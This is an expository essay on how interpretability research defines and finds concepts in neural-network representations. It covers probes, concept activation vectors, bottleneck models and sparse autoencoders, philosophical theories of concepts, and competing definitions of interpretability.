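# What Counts as a Concept in a Learned Representation

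## Items, learned representations and the search for concepts

Interpretability is the study of what trained machine-learning models have learned and why they behave as they do. Much of it is a search for concepts. Researchers examine the numbers a model computes as it turns a photograph or a sentence into an answer, and report finding concepts such as stripes, bone spurs or truth among them.

What such a report means depends on how it defines "concept", and the field has no agreed definition. On one working definition, a concept is a latent but meaningful property of an item, where "latent" means that the data do not record the property and someone has to infer it. Other researchers mean a set of items, a hidden cause of the data, a structure inside the model, or something that a person can name. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, a review of work on image models, uses "semantic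 concept" only for notions that natural language can describe. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of attempts to explain models by their internal workings, define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, which people may have no words for. Two teams using different definitions could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a concept is present.

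### From an item to a list of numbers

An item is one thing that a model represents, such as a text, an image, a product or a film that a user has watched. The models are mostly neural networks, which process an item in steps called layers. Software first turns the item into numbers, such as pixel values or codes for pieces of words. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on a new list of numbers. This list is the model's representation of the item at that layer. Researchers write it as a vector $h$ and treat it as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. For example, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses sentences from Yelp reviews, each of which an OpenAI model has turned into 1,536 numbers.

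Nobody decides what those 1,536 numbers stand for. Training adjusts the network's weights until the outputs are good, and any list of numbers that leads to good outputs will do. In a spreadsheet of hotel reviews, by contrast, someone chose the columns (city, date, stars) before filling them in.

In some parts of a network, there is also a mathematical reason not to expect the 412th number to mean anything by itself. If the next step multiplies $h$ by a matrix $W$, we can rotate the space, so that every $h$ becomes $Rh$, and replace $W$ with $WR^{-1}$. The next step then computes $WR^{-1}Rh = Wh$, so the model behaves as before even though the individual numbers have changed. Barez and colleagues describe such a space as having a non-privileged basis. Their example is the residual stream of a language model, the running total to which successive layers add their outputs.

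The argument fails inside multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks that sit between stretches of the residual stream. There the network applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, so a rotation would change the result. The coordinates, which researchers call neurons, are therefore special, but they have no labels. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata recalls the best-known difficult case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. They came to think that most neurons were like this, and many gave up on interpreting them one by one.

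That pessimism now looks overdone. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) have one main function. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. They found neurons adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs because it fires on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the Gospels, but in both cases it adds the word "John". Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, reach a similarly hopeful result but warn that whether a neuron is judged polysemantic can depend on what counts as a single concept. A coordinate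 may well have a meaning, then, but researchers still have to find it and argue for it.

### Four methods

Suppose a model predicts star ratings from hotel reviews, and a researcher wants to know whether its representations contain information about noise. Researchers commonly use four methods to find out.

A **probe** is a simple classifier that predicts a labelled property from a representation. The researcher marks each review as a noise complaint or not, records $h$ for each, and trains a classifier on the pairs without changing the original model. The classifier is usually linear, with the score $w \cdot h + b$, and the researcher gets an accuracy figure and a direction $w$. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe by Bürger and colleagues that, after some preprocessing, separates true from false statements with 94% accuracy, using activations from layer 12 of the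 language model Llama-3-8B. High accuracy can mislead, because a flexible probe may memorise its training labels. Hewitt and Liang therefore train a second probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the first probe's. Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers* that even when a probe has not memorised its labels, high accuracy shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a property never varied, so that it could not help with the task, and found that probes could still learn to predict the property.

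A **concept activation vector** puts the probe's direction to work. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, start from a set of examples that a user picks, such as photographs of striped things, and a set of random photographs. They train a linear classifier to separate the two sets at some layer and take the vector $v$ at right angles to the boundary. Then they ask how the model's score $s_k$ for a class $k$, say "zebra", changes as the representation moves a little way along $v$:

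$$S(x) = \nabla s_k(h) \cdot v$$

The share of zebra photographs for which $S$ is positive, between 0 and 1, measures how often a small step along the direction raises the zebra score. A probe's accuracy does not measure this. Kim and colleagues point out that any set of images yields a vector, even a random set. They therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with fresh random photographs, and keep only concepts for which the share differs reliably from 0.5.

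In a **concept bottleneck model**, the researcher builds the concepts in. The models in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) have the form $f(g(x))$, where $g$ turns an image into one number for each concept on a list drawn up in advance, and $f$ makes the prediction from those numbers alone. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calls $g$ the "concept detectors" and $f$ the "front-end model". For knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues used ten clinical concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the best versions predicted the severity of arthritis slightly better than a standard model did (an error of 0.418 against 0.441). On 200 species of bird, with 112 attributes such as wing colour, the best version did slightly worse than the standard model (19.9% error against 17.5%). Each coordinate has a name from the start, and a user can overwrite its value.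 If a smudge on the x-ray has pushed up the value for bone spurs, a radiologist can correct it and see how the prediction changes. However, someone has to choose the concepts and label the training data, and the method cannot find concepts outside the list. Probing an ordinary model is not an equivalent substitute, since linear probes on the standard bird classifier got the attributes wrong 9.3% of the time, about three times as often as the bottleneck models did.

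A **sparse autoencoder** needs no labels at all. It is a second, small network that rewrites a representation $h$ as a longer list $a$ in which most entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild $h$ from that list. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, lightly adapted, the encoder and decoder are

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(h - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,a + b_{\mathrm{dec}},$$

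where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, the $W$ terms are weight matrices and the $b$ terms are constant offsets. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the absolute values in $a$, and $\lambda$ controls its strength. Penalising the number of non-zero entries would be more direct, but that number does not change smoothly as the weights change, so it provides no useful gradient for training. As Barez and colleagues explain, the network could lower the penalty without making anything sparser by shrinking every entry of $a$ and lengthening the columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ to compensate. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing the length of each column at one. Another common design drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries of $a$ for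 each item.

Each coordinate of $a$ is called a latent. (The adjective "latent" has a different meaning and describes properties that the data do not record.) A latent is active on an item when its value is above zero. Its column in $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a direction in the original space, so the autoencoder in effect describes each representation as a sum of a few directions out of many. The method has produced millions of latents on large language models. Researchers dispute whether it improves on the model's own neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders.

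None of those latents comes with a name, and nothing in the training objective refers to meaning. According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers in practice name a latent by collecting the examples that activate it most strongly and looking for what they share. Researchers using a sparse autoencoder therefore start from something in the model and look for a concept, whereas those using a probe, a concept activation vector or a bottleneck start from a concept and find or build something in the model to match it.

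### Content and vehicle

Philosophers of mind call the two things that have to match the content and the vehicle of a representation. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher who works on representation in minds and brains, recommends these terms to interpretability researchers. The content is what the representation is about, such as an object, a property, a category or a relation. The vehicle is whatever carries that content. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In the truth probe of Bürger and colleagues, the content is whether a statement is true, and the candidate vehicle is a pattern of activations at layer 12.

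The terms "content" and "vehicle" separate two easily confused questions, what a model represents and how it represents it. A researcher can know every weight that makes up a vehicle and still be wrong about its content. A researcher may also have good behavioural evidence that a model distinguishes dogs from other fluffy things without knowing which part of the network is responsible.

Researchers use the word "feature" both for a vehicle, a structure inside the model, and for the content it represents. The essay quotes an influential 2020 paper on circuits by Olah and colleagues, which says that "features are connected by weights", making a feature a part of the network. The same paper describes neurons that recognise "dog related features", which are properties of dogs. Later papers still use the word in both senses. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026),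 probes "predict features from representations", so a feature is content, while Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations, which is a vehicle. In what follows, a feature is a structure inside the model, such as a neuron, a direction or a subspace, that someone says stands for a concept.

### Eight hotel reviews

In a hypothetical example, a researcher has trained a sparse autoencoder on a model's representations of hotel reviews and is looking at one latent, L, and eight reviews, R1 to R8. R1 to R4 complain about noise, though R4 uses no word for sound. It might read, "We finally slept when the wedding party downstairs went home at four." R5 praises a quiet room. R6 to R8 are about other things, such as breakfast and parking.

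| Review | What the guest writes about noise | Latent L |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Complains | Active |
| R2 | Complains | Active |
| R3 | Complains | Active |
| R4 | Complains, without any word for sound | Inactive |
| R5 | Praises a quiet room | Active |
| R6 | Nothing | Inactive |
| R7 | Nothing | Inactive |
| R8 | Nothing | Inactive |

The researcher sees that three of the four reviews that activate L are complaints about noise, and labels it "noise complaints".

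The vehicle, L, is one coordinate with known weights, and anyone who has the model and the autoencoder can compute its value on a ninth review. The label "noise complaints" is a claim about L's content, and it fits six of the eight reviews. The researcher might treat R4 and R5 as ordinary errors, since a fire alarm that goes off over burnt toast is still a fire alarm. A colleague reading the same table might answer that L was never about complaints. Is "noise complaints" the right label for L, and what would make it right?

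## A concept as a latent but meaningful property of an item

Under the working definition, "noise complaints" has to name a property of hotel reviews, and the latent L at best represents that property. Complaining about noise could therefore be a concept even if the researcher is wrong that L responds to it.

*Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022), a study of the language model BERT, loosely defines a concept as "a group of words that are meaningful". Its examples range from the names of ice-hockey teams to words beginning with "anti". In the working definition, a concept is a property rather than a group of words, but both definitions rely on the word "meaningful".

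### "Property"

Philosophers seldom use "concept" for a property. Many mean a mental representation that a person uses to think about, for example, dogs. Others mean an ability, such as telling dogs from cats and drawing conclusions from the fact that something is a dog. A tradition going back to Gottlob Frege treats concepts as abstract objects, the senses that words express and that different people can grasp. The property of being a dog is none of these, and dogs would have it even if nobody had ever thought about them.

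Defining a concept as a property rather than an ability affects what it takes for a model to "have" one. If concepts are abilities, having one depends on what the model can do. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (2026) lists thirteen operations drawn from research on animals, people and AI, including judging similarity, combining simple concepts into complex ones and extending a concept to new instances. On the working definition, the concept is a property, and a person or a model performs these operations with a representation of it. So a model that identifies dogs perfectly but cannot combine "dog" with "wet" has a poor grasp of the same concept that people have, rather than a lesser concept of its own.

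Otsuka (2024), in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, sorts theories from philosophy, cognitive science and machine learning into four families, based on abstraction, similarity, function and invariance. These families differ on which properties count as concepts.

On the abstraction view, people form a concept by ignoring the differences between things and keeping what they share. Each concept has an extent (the items it applies to) and an intent (the properties that define it). Formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics, defines this precisely. A pair $(I, E)$ is a concept if $I$ contains just the properties that all the items in $E$ share, and $E$ contains just the items that have all the properties in $I$. Suppose someone marks the eight hotel reviews for three properties: being about noise, complaining about noise, and using a word for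 sound (counting "quiet" as one). R4 and R5 share only being about noise. R1 to R3 have that property too, so R4 and R5 alone are not the extent of any concept. The four reviews that activate L, however, are exactly the extent of "is about noise and uses a word for sound". This rival label appears only because someone included words for sound in the table. Otsuka notes that the results depend heavily on the list of attributes, and that getting such lists from human experts was one of the main obstacles in early AI.

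Ludwig Wittgenstein objected that many concepts have no defining properties. Football, Go and Tetris are all games, but it is hard to find anything that all games share. On the similarity view, a concept is a cluster of items that lie close together, where the distance between items $a$ and $b$ might be

$$d(a,b) = \sum_i w_i\,\lvert x_i(a) - x_i(b)\rvert.$$

Here $x_i(a)$ is the value of $a$ on dimension $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight of that dimension. This explains why people take longer to classify an eel as a fish than to classify a trout as one, which a list of defining properties does not explain. It also means that membership comes in degrees and depends on the weights, so an item can leave a cluster when the weights change, even if the item itself stays the same.

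The functional view starts from the nineteenth-century philosopher Hermann Lotze's complaint that ignoring the differences between cherries and raw meat produces the concept "red juicy food", which seems too arbitrary to count. Lotze thought the features of a real concept constrain one another, as an animal's way of breathing has to suit its way of moving. One of Otsuka's examples is healthy food. A function maps each food to its calories, fibre and protein, and the healthy foods are those whose values fall in a certain region. Kale and lentils belong together because their values fall in that region, and a food that nobody has classified yet can be classified the same way.

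The invariance view characterizes a concept by the changes that leave the classification the same. If $G$ is a set of transformations of an item $x$, a representation $\phi$ is invariant when $\phi(g(x)) = \phi(x)$ for every $g$ in $G$. For example, a face is the same person's face from any angle. For hotel reviews, one natural transformation is rewording. If a review complains about noise, a faithful rewording will too, but it may not keep a word for sound. R4 complains about noise without any such word, and L is inactive on it, so L lacks the invariance its label would require.

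The word "property" is neutral among these four views, so the working definition is easy to accept but also permissive. Being a red juicy food is as much a property as being a dog.

### "Latent"

It makes more sense to call a property latent when the model has to infer it from its input than when nobody has written it down. An x-ray arrives as pixel values with no entry for bone spurs, so the model has to infer them even if researchers have already labeled them. Under the weaker definition, which requires only that nobody wrote the property down, the bone spurs in Koh and colleagues' knee x-rays would not qualify as a concept, because the training data included labels for them. Complaining about noise would qualify in the hotel data, which have no column for it, but would stop qualifying once a few readers had filled one in.

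In its strong sense, a latent property is a hidden variable that explains the data. Psychologists who design questionnaires have argued for decades over whether such variables exist. In a simple factor model, a person's answer to question $j$ is

$$x_j = \lambda_j \eta + \varepsilon_j,$$

where $\eta$ is the person's level of, say, anxiety, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the question depends on it, and $\varepsilon_j$ is noise specific to that question. Among people with the same $\eta$, answers to different questions are independent, so the answers correlate across the population only because they all depend on $\eta$. As *Network Psychometrics* (2016) points out, this gives $\eta$ all the formal properties of a common cause.

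*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) distinguishes three readings of $\eta$. A realist thinks that anxiety exists whether or not anyone measures it, and that it produces the answers. A constructivist thinks that researchers construct $\eta$ and that it need not exist apart from their theories. An operationalist thinks that $\eta$ is only a numerical device for summarising the answers. The paper argues for realism because factor models allow two different questionnaires to measure the same $\eta$, which makes little sense if $\eta$ merely summarises the answers to one of them. It adds that a model of the differences between people does not show that $\eta$ operates within any one person.

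The same mathematics can be used without assuming that $\eta$ causes the answers. *Network Psychometrics* describes an interpretation in which $\eta$ belongs to a large domain of possible questions and the questionnaire is a sample from that domain. Inferring $\eta$ is then a statistical generalisation, like estimating how good someone is at addition from twenty sums. *Constructed measures and causal inference* (2020) warns that a model with one factor can fit well even if that factor is not what has the causal effect. For example, a single "comfort" factor might fit guests' ratings of noise, light and bedding even if only noise makes them leave early.

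A sparse autoencoder is like a factor model in which most factors are zero for any given item, and low reconstruction error leaves the same question open. The working definition requires a mild realism. If complaining about noise is a property of reviews, there is a fact about whether R4 has it. If R4 does, a latent meant to detect such complaints makes an error when it is inactive on R4. An operationalist who equates the concept with L's activations cannot call this an error. But the definition does not require the property to cause anything. A review can complain about noise even if "complaining about noise" was not one of the hidden factors that produced its words.

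### "Meaningful"

A latent property can be of no interest to anyone, such as whether a hotel review has more words starting with letters from the first half of the alphabet than from the second. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude properties like this, as well as "red juicy food", but it does not specify to whom a property must be meaningful or how to check.

In the BERT study, researchers grouped BERT's representations of words in context into clusters, and counted a cluster as a concept only if human annotators could give it a linguistic meaning. They called the remaining clusters uninterpretable, but allowed that BERT might have learned relations that people cannot comprehend. Whether a cluster counts as a concept therefore depends on what the annotators know. Someone who has never followed ice hockey, for example, might not recognize "Penguins, Sharks, Flames, Stars" as a list of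 teams.

Otsuka describes an attempt by Higgins and colleagues to define meaningful properties without relying on annotators. If the ways in which things can change divide into independent kinds, $G = G_1 \times \dots \times G_n$, a representation space is "disentangled" when it divides in the same way, $Z = Z_1 \times \dots \times Z_n$, so that a change of kind $G_i$ affects only $Z_i$. A meaningful property is then one of the independent ways in which things vary. If making someone's hair longer in a picture also changes the value for hair colour, the representation is not disentangled. Nobody has to recognise or name the properties, but someone has to decide which changes count. Position and rotation are obvious choices for images, but there is no agreed list for hotel reviews.

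### "Of an item"

The last words of the definition exclude properties of the model. If a model is uncertain whether to give a review three stars or four, that uncertainty is a state of the model. A researcher might well find a direction in the model's representations that corresponds to it, but under the working definition that direction does not represent a concept. One could argue that the review has the property of "being hard for this model to rate", but the same argument would turn any fact about a model into a property of its inputs. The definition needs a rule against this but doesn't have one.

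A study also has to specify what its items are. If the items are texts, the concept "dog" is the property of mentioning dogs rather than being one. Treating the items as texts helps with a puzzle from Frege's tradition. Someone can believe that a glass contains water without believing that it contains H₂O, which suggests two concepts, although being water and being H₂O are arguably the same property. But using the word "water" and using the formula are different properties of a text, so a researcher who finds a separate latent for each can say that the latents respond to different properties.

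Relations are harder to treat as properties of a single item. Whether a hotel is "cheaper than the hotel next door" depends on both hotels' prices, so it can gain this property when the neighbour raises prices.

### Forty-nine dimensions of everyday objects

In *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior*, Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019) sought to find the properties people use to compare objects, without asking them to list any. They showed online workers uncaptioned photographs, three at a time, drawn from 1,854 kinds of object, and the workers picked the odd one out. Which property matters for comparing two objects depends on the third. A tomato goes with milk if the third object is a table, because both are food. If the other two objects are a lipstick and a rock, the tomato might go with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because both can be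 thrown. After removing suspect responses, the researchers had 1,450,119 judgements, covering about 0.13% of the possible triplets.

Their model gives each object $i$ a list of non-negative numbers $x_i$ and measures the similarity of two objects by the dot product of their lists. The probability that people pair $i$ with $j$ and reject $k$ is

$$\Pr(\{i,j\}) = \frac{e^{x_i \cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i \cdot x_j} + e^{x_i \cdot x_k} + e^{x_j \cdot x_k}}.$$

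Training adjusts the numbers to make the observed choices probable, with the same kind of sparsity penalty as in a sparse autoencoder. The model started with 90 dimensions, but many shrank to almost nothing. 49 remained, and the model uses about 14 of them for a typical object.

On new triplets, the model predicted people's choices 63.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 49.3% for the best of the comparison models, which used representations derived from text. No model could do much better than 67.3%, because that is how often people agree with the majority choice. The model therefore achieved about nine-tenths of the possible improvement over guessing.

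The 49 dimensions came without names. To interpret them, Zheng and colleagues took a published collection of 5,929 features that people had listed for objects, such as "is red" and "made of metal", and tested how well these features predicted each dimension. The median correlation was 0.58, and the most useful features suggested what each dimension was about. *How the mind sees the world* (Riesenhuber, 2020), a commentary on a later paper about the same dimensions, reports that participants also named most of them easily and consistently, using labels such as "food-related" and "red". In another test, participants saw only example images from the high and low ends of a dimension and rated further objects on it. Their ratings predicted which objects people would find similar. This is good evidence that the dimensions mean something to people, whether or not they can find the right word for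 them.

It is less clear that there are exactly 49 dimensions. When Zheng and colleagues retrained the model 11 times from different random starting points, they got between 47 and 50 dimensions, and on average only about 39 had a close match in another run. Hebart, Contier and colleagues later fitted the model to 4.70 million judgements and got 66 dimensions (*THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, 2023). Some of these came from splitting old dimensions, such as one that had combined "plant-related" and "green". Yet the 66-dimension model predicted choices no better than the 49-dimension one (64.1% against 64.6%).

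The penalty explains part of this. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are all the objects' values on two very similar dimensions. The model can replace both with the single dimension $(X_1 + X_2)/\sqrt{2}$, which leaves the similarities almost unchanged and cuts the penalty for those dimensions by about 29%. It will therefore merge "green" and "plant-related" unless the data contain enough green cars and brown roots for the worse fit to outweigh the smaller penalty. Zheng and colleagues reply that ordinary data may not be enough to separate such similar dimensions anyway. *VICE* (Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues, 2022) replaced the penalty with a different assumption about how the values are distributed and got more reproducible dimensions. A realist can take that as progress towards the true list, though an operationalist can answer that the list depends on the method.

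The dimensions also describe people in general better than any one person. When Hebart and colleagues showed some participants the same triplet again after 16 to 20 others, the participants repeated their choice 86% of the time, whereas different people agree about 68% of the time. Memory probably inflated the 86%, but the gap suggests that individuals have stable habits of comparison that the shared dimensions miss. Borsboom and colleagues placed the same restriction on questionnaires.

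Being red is a property of the photographed tomato, but a high value for "red" in the model mixes how red the tomato is with how much people care about redness. This is because the model has no fixed scale, and Zheng and colleagues observe that larger values can reflect how much a dimension matters to people's decisions. The values for an object also depend on a single image. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* points out that the model learned from one image of each object, so if the apple was red, the model has no information about green apples. That later study used another neural network to estimate the dimensions for each photograph separately. When another team showed people nouns instead of photographs, the judgements gave 50 dimensions. *Comparing the Multidimensional Mental Representations of Object Images and Object Nouns*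 reports a correlation of 0.83 between the similarities derived from words and those derived from images, which is high, but some properties may still belong to the picture rather than to the kind of thing it shows.

### Comedies, old films and popular films

The phrase "of an item" is harder to apply to recommender systems. Matrix factorisation, a standard method, gives each user $u$ and each film $i$ a list of numbers, $e_u$ and $e_i$, and predicts the user's interest in the film as the dot product $e_u \cdot e_i$. Training adjusts the numbers to fit a record of who watched or rated what, without using the film itself, its title or its genre.

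Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, trained sparse autoencoders on such representations, using films from the MovieLens dataset and musicians from Last.FM. To preserve the recommendations as well as the values in the representations, they fed the reconstructions back into the unchanged recommender and penalised the squared difference between the old and new predictions. The language model GPT-4.5 proposed a label for each latent based on the items that activated it most strongly, and the researchers checked the labels against the datasets' genre tags.

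Several labels fitted their latents very well. In the matrix factorisation model for films, the 50 films that most strongly activated the comedy latent were all comedies, and the labels for the horror and science-fiction latents were equally accurate. Other labels fitted less well. Nine of the top ten films for the "action" latent were action films, but only 60% of the top 50 were. Only four of the top ten for the "animation" latent were animated. Some latents combined genre with period, such as 1990s action films, and one responded to films from before 1970. Another responded to popularity. Its ten most strongly activating films were on average in the top 4.35% by popularity, and the corresponding figure in a second recommender, which used a neural network, was 1.04%.

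Genre fits the working definition well. MovieLens records genres, but the recommender does not receive them, so they are latent to it. It can infer that a film is a comedy only from who watched it, but being a comedy is still a property of the film, not of its audience. A film's genre and release year would stay the same if everyone who had rated it left the service.

A popular film would not stay popular. If $U$ is the set of users, the popularity of film $i$ is

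$$p_U(i) = \frac{\text{number of users in } U \text{ who rated } i}{\text{number of users in } U},$$

and a change in $U$ can change it without anyone touching the film. The simplest repair is to fix $U$ and speak of "being popular among MovieLens users", which is a property of each film. The price is that the concept no longer travels. A popularity latent in a different recommender, with different users, stands for a different property even if it has the same label.

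Popularity is also barely latent. The training data have no column for it, but anyone can calculate it by counting each film's ratings. Recommenders of this kind also need training examples of films that a user did not choose, and Arviv and colleagues sampled popular films more often for these examples. The popularity latent might therefore partly reflect this sampling choice, as well as users' tastes.

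The latent still matters, because someone checking whether a service buries obscure films would want to know about it before any of the genre latents. But methods for finding meaningful properties can give misleading results for a relational one. Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026), in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, studied about 182,000 products from Amazon Fashion and warned that popularity may become entangled with what the products are. They scored each latent by how similar its most strongly activating products were to one another, using the recommender's own representations to measure similarity. If those representations place bestsellers close together, a latent that responds to a mixture of bestselling socks and handbags will score well, even though a shopper may see little similarity between them.

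Methods that name latents from product descriptions have the opposite bias. *Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) interprets latents partly with TF-IDF, a formula that picks out words common in one group of texts and rare elsewhere. TF-IDF can use product titles to label a latent "sandals", but it is unlikely to label one "popular", because popular products don't have to share any words.

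Alfasi and colleagues also found latents associated with women's products, and changing their activations shifted the balance of men's and women's items in the recommendations. "Women's" could be a property of the product, which the shop lists under women's clothing, or a relation to the people who buy it. The two usually coincide, so the same latent could represent either one, but they differ for a jacket from the men's section that many women buy.

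### Where this leaves the label on L

The working definition includes graded properties such as redness, and properties that no model represents. It probably includes "written by someone who never stayed at the hotel", which is true or false of every review even if nothing in the text indicates which. It excludes L itself, as well as the set of reviews that activate L and the skill of sorting reviews. It also excludes the guest's star rating if the model receives that rating as an input. Popularity qualifies only once someone has specified the users.

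The definition leaves open whether "green" and "plant-related" are one concept or two, who has to find a property meaningful, and whether a concept must cause anything. It also doesn't determine how to label L. Complaining about noise and using a word for sound are both latent properties of reviews that mean something to a reader. L matches noise complaints on six of the eight reviews and sound words on all eight, so sound words are the better guess, but noise complaints would be much more useful to a hotel manager.

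## Why interpretability is hard to define

Researchers have argued for at least ten years about what "interpretable" means. Replacing the vague word "meaningful" with it in the working definition, so that a concept is a latent property that a person can interpret, would therefore not make the definition clearer.

### One word for several aims

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, noticed that papers often called a model interpretable without defining the term. Lipton concluded that the term had no settled meaning, rather than a definition that everyone agreed on but nobody had written down.

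Lipton argues that people ask for interpretability when a model's accuracy on test data leaves out something they care about, and different people care about different things. In one of his examples, a model predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would give patients with asthma less care, and the pattern would no longer hold. Explaining how the model uses asthma would expose this danger. A rejected loan applicant instead needs grounds to contest the decision.

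Researchers mean different things by an interpretable model. Some mean a transparent model, and Lipton distinguishes three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and step has an intuitive explanation. It has algorithmic transparency if people understand how its training behaves, for example because they can prove that training reaches a unique solution. Others mean a model whose decisions someone can explain afterward, perhaps by pointing to similar past cases, without showing how the model works.

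A model can have one of these properties and lack the others. Mathematicians understand the training of linear models well, but nobody can work through one with many thousands of inputs, and a compact neural network might be easier to simulate. Even a small linear model can mislead. Its weight for vaccination might suggest that vaccines raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether age is also an input. People have none of the three kinds of transparency, yet they often explain their decisions, though not always honestly. Lipton mentions college admissions, where talk of "leadership" has often disguised discrimination.

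Lipton argues that anyone who calls a model interpretable should fix a specific definition. Suppose a hotel company says that its model for predicting star ratings from reviews is interpretable. If the company means "simulatable", a sceptic can agree on a time limit with the company, give someone the model's weights and a review, and time how long they take to work out the rating. Without a specific definition, no result could prove the company's claim wrong.

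### From evaluation to prediction

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a person can understand. But "explain" and "understand" are also hard to define, and Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledge that explanation has no formal definition. They observe that most researchers rely on knowing interpretability when they see it. They therefore focus on how to evaluate interpretability and describe three ways to do so.

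In an application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do their real work. For example, doctors might make diagnoses using a model's explanations while researchers measure whether the doctors catch more errors. A human-grounded evaluation gives a simpler task to people without special training. In one such task, forward simulation, participants see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In another, they also see the output and say what change to the input would alter it. In a functionally grounded evaluation, researchers measure a stand-in for interpretability, such as the number of inputs a model uses, without human participants.

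Evaluations with real users test what those users need, but they are expensive, and the results may not apply to other tasks. Measuring a proxy for understanding, such as sparsity, costs less, but it provides evidence about understanding only if earlier studies with people have linked the two. For example, finding that one sparse autoencoder has fewer active latents per review than another can refute the claim that the second is sparser, but not the claim that people understand the second better.

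Interpretability can also be defined in terms of forward simulation. In 2016 Kim, Khanna and Koyejo proposed that a method is interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. The textbook chapter *Interpretability* gives a version of this definition that allows for degrees. It also gives Miller's definition, which is the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision. Prediction is easier to test than understanding because researchers can count correct predictions.

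But predictability is a poor replacement for meaningfulness. If a latent responded to the first letters of a review's words, a person could predict it perfectly by counting, yet "meaningful" was supposed to exclude such properties. Conversely, sarcasm matters to readers of reviews even if nobody can predict how a given model will respond to it. The 2016 proposal also applies predictability to methods, whereas the working definition applies "meaningful" to properties of items.

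### Doubts about defining it at all

Some writers would rather do without the term "interpretability". In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) challenges the common view that machine learning has a "black box problem". Krishnan argues that "interpretable" and related terms lack precise meanings when applied to algorithms, which makes them hard to use in solving the problems that led people to ask for interpretability. For example, a company worried that its hiring model discriminates could compare the model's decisions on equally qualified men and women without defining "interpretable".

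Doshi-Velez and Kim accept part of Krishnan's argument. They point out that researchers on fairness and privacy formalised some of their criteria and made progress without needing interpretability. But they think people need explanations when nobody can state the goal completely. An engineer cannot list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail, and a company cannot test for a bias it has not thought of. The disagreement is therefore about how often people can say in advance what they want to know. Much research on learned representations aims at scientific understanding, which Doshi-Velez and Kim count among the goals that nobody can state completely, so Krishnan's argument is weaker there than for hiring.

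Another response is to keep the word "interpretability" but divide it into types. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, proposes distinguishing these types by the parts of machine learning that researchers want to explain and the parts they use to explain them.

Murphy claims in a 2023 textbook on probabilistic machine learning that interpretability has no universal mathematical definition and never will have one. The usual argument is that interpretability depends on the user and the task. A radiologist and a programmer looking at the same x-ray model will find different things easy to follow, so a formula based only on the model seems bound to be wrong for one of them.

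### Interpretability as inference equivariance

The most developed reply puts the user into the formula. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, start with a model $m$ that turns inputs into outputs. They represent the user by a second function, $h$, which stands for the user's own reasoning. A translation $\tau$ puts the model's inputs and outputs into the user's terms. The model is interpretable to the user, via that translation, if this diagram commutes:

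$$
\begin{array}{ccc}
X^{(m)} & \xrightarrow{\;\;m\;\;} & Y^{(m)} \\
{\scriptstyle \tau}\big\downarrow & & \big\downarrow{\scriptstyle \tau} \\
X^{(h)} & \xrightarrow{\;\;h\;\;} & Y^{(h)}
\end{array}
$$

A diagram commutes when both routes from the top left to the bottom right give the same result. Here that means

$$\tau(m(x)) = h(\tau(x)) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

Running the model and then translating its answer must give the same result as translating the input and letting the user work out the answer. Barbiero and colleagues call this requirement inference equivariance.

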